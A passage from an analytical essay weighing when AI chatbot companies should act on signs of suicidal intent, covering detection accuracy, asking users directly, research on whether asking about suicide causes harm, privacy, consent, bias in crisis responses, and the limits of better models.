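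These are people's own explanations, and people who post about a bad hospital stay are unlikely to be typical. None of the studies compares disclosure before and after a change in the rules, and none concerns chatbots. Still, one participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) valued a chatbot for "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse for my honest thought". If that is why people confide in chatbots, a visible policy of calling the police could discourage disclosure more than it would in a clinic.

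A company could look for this effect by comparing how often users mention suicide before and after it announces a new kind of report. It would have to keep the same chatbot model throughout.

### Asking instead of inferring

If a system can't tell who wrote the goodbye-letter message, the chatbot can ask, and the answer determines what happens next. An unnecessary question does little harm, so the threshold for asking need not be much higher than the one for showing a crisis-line number.

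Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 people flagged in the million-user example whether they are planning to kill themselves. Assume that half of the people planning suicide say yes, and that 2% of the others also say yes, perhaps as a joke or in character. The chatbot gets about 675 correct yeses and 200 false ones, so 77% of the yeses are correct, far above the 20% needed to message a relative. About 6% of the people who say no are also planning suicide, so the company should still show the crisis-line number to everyone who says no.

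Koko's software similarly asked the people it had flagged what was troubling them most and let them say that it had misjudged them. Of the 1,580 people, 65.5% said they were in crisis, about 18% said the software was wrong, and about 17% said they had been writing about someone else. The classifiers' precision against trained coders' labels was 90%, but the coders had judged only whether a post contained the language of a crisis. Asking separated people in danger from worried friends, which rereading the posts could not do reliably.

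The denials weren't entirely reliable either. Among those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% of those who had said the software was wrong reported using a crisis service. The figure was 47.8% for those who had been writing about someone else, although some of them may have called on a friend's behalf.

In one survey, a third of 103 general practitioners in England thought that asking about suicidal behaviour might cause thoughts of self-harm. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In the largest trial that isolated the effect of asking, 1,172 school students who were asked about suicide were less distressed two days later than 1,170 who were not.

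Several of the 13 papers are weaker evidence because they tested a school programme or telephone counselling, whose benefits could hide harm from asking the question. An average can also hide individual reactions. In a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts, ratings of suicidality rose during 16.4% of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5%.

Other reviews and trials found similar results. *What's the harm in asking?* combined eight studies comparing people who were and were not asked, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, though it called for more trials with a low risk of bias. *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) describes a randomised trial in general practice in which six questions about suicide did not make depressed patients more likely to feel that life was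 not worth living. The Mental Elf, a blog that summarises research, reports a meta-analysis in which taking part in suicide research was often beneficial, with gains twice as large for adolescents as for adults.

A minority of people find the questions upsetting. Some women interviewed in India for *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions* considered them unacceptable around pregnancy, though others thought they were important. This drawback is real but seems modest.

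Direct questions also produce more informative text. Wiebel and colleagues had 812 adults answer prompts about their mental health, suicidal thoughts, medical history and depression, which typically took under five minutes. In a held-out group of 212, their model's estimates of how much support each person needed correlated at 0.82 with psychotherapists' judgements. Word counts from whole ChatGPT histories barely beat chance at identifying depression. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wiebel's team deliberately recruited many people with depression or anxiety, and the therapists saw the same written answers along with interviews and questionnaires. But it makes sense that five minutes of answers about mental health would contain more evidence of it than a year of chats about unrelated tasks such as emails and recipes.

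Asking people about suicidal plans cannot identify those who are determined to hide them. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) reports that most people in Britain who died by suicide while in contact with mental-health services had been rated low-risk at their last contact, even though the professionals could ask them about their plans.

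### The case for acting on weak evidence

People who want companies to act early usually argue that B, the benefit of intervening, should be large because a missed death can't be undone, while an unnecessary message can. Critics reply that B is large only if the intervention prevents deaths, and that very few of the people flagged would have died. The best answer is that B should also include the benefit of relieving distress.

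The argument from irreversibility can also justify intervening with every user. If B were 1,000 times C, the threshold would be 0.1%, which is below the 0.15% of users who are planning suicide, so the company should show everyone a crisis-line number without using a classifier. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because a permanent link in the menu would do much the same with almost no downside. They can't accept sending police to everyone, since a visit can also end in death.

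The other main premise is that light interventions do little harm to people who don't need them. Critics point out that at 99% specificity, a company with a billion weekly users would show a crisis line number to about ten million people a week who didn't need it, but the same system would also show it to 1.35 million people who were planning suicide. Having more users increases the benefits and the mistakes in the same proportion, so scale alone doesn't raise the threshold for acting.

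Scale does matter when a resource is limited. If one in a hundred of those ten million people called the helpline, it would get 100,000 extra calls a week, and people in real crisis might wait longer. Scale also matters when one model makes every decision. Different clinicians make different mistakes, but if an update caused the model to mistake grief for suicidal intent, it would make that mistake with everyone on the same day.

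### The case against

Reviewing a flag intrudes on the user's privacy even if the flag turns out to be wrong. In the million-user example, reviewing every flag means reading the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who are not planning suicide. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) argues that people who use chatbots for their mental health create records far more sensitive than search logs, yet its participants hardly mentioned privacy. Many users wrongly believe that laws such as HIPAA, the American health-privacy act, protect their chats, according to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026). *Engagement-Optimized Care* adds that lawyers can subpoena the conversations.

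Defenders can answer that the company already holds the text, and that a classifier that only changes the next reply need not show the text to a person or create a new record. That is a good defence of automatic prompts, but it doesn't cover human review, stored safety notes or referrals. For those, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) argues for legally enforceable oversight.

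Consent raises a similar problem. People who misunderstand which laws protect them have not meaningfully agreed to a report by accepting the terms of service. Many people would also refuse if asked. WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024) reports that nearly 90% of participants in a national study by Trans Lifeline, a peer-support organisation that criticises 988's practices, did not want to interact with emergency services. The best reply is that a crisis can impair the judgement that consent depends on, and that doctors may also break confidentiality when someone is in danger.

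Agreeing in advance avoids much of this conflict. Users can do this by naming a Trusted Contact, and the analysis of TikTok posts suggests that clinicians and patients could also agree beforehand on when hospital would be necessary. People may then disclose more because they know what will happen. If someone hasn't agreed to anything in advance, a company still has to choose between acting without their consent and only giving them a phone number.

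A classifier that is less accurate on one group's language gives a lower p for that group, so the same flag could justify a message to one user's relative but not another's. A mistake can also do more harm to some people than to others. *The weaponization of medicine* argues that people may stereotype young Black people with psychotic symptoms as dangerous, which can lead to police involvement and a greater risk of harm.

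The figures on crisis responses are harder to interpret. Goldman, Elser and colleagues (2025) found that 53% of the Georgia crisis-line callers whom staff transferred to 911 were Black, and that the reasons for transfer differed by race. Without the racial make-up of all callers, this doesn't show that staff were more likely to transfer Black callers. Ward's team found that Black people were 15% of the victims in police shootings involving mental illness or substance use and 23% in other police shootings. They suspect this might partly be because news reports mention mental health more often when the victim is white.

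Defenders of automatic detection can argue that human judgement is biased too, and that a company can test a classifier on each group before using it, which nobody can do with a worried neighbour. This argument holds only if the company runs the tests and publishes the results.

### What better models could change

Supporters of automatic intervention expect accuracy to rise, and it probably will. A stronger model can read a whole history at once, notice that the user mentioned chapter twelve last month, and distinguish jokes from plans more often. More diverse training data may narrow some gaps in accuracy between groups. With fewer false alarms, p rises, and a flag that today justifies only giving the user a crisis-line number might justify messaging a relative. Better models could also ask better questions, which may help more than better reading because the answers add new evidence.

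A model can't recover information that isn't in the transcript. If three in ten people who send a particular message are in danger and nothing else in their logs distinguishes them, even the best possible model can only estimate a 30% risk for each. It also can't be sure what someone will do tomorrow or detect every careful lie. If groups differ in how they express despair, or in whether they write about it at all, more data may not equalise the error rates between them.

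Better accuracy also doesn't help estimate B and C. A company that could identify suicidal users with certainty would still not know whether a police visit helps them. Koko's trial shows that a company can study some of this quickly, by randomly varying what users see after a flag and asking them about it hours later. Jaroszewski and colleagues also ask how much users should know about such experiments, which matters more when the participants are in crisis. A company could start with the mildest comparison, between a crisis-line number alone and the same number with a direct question.
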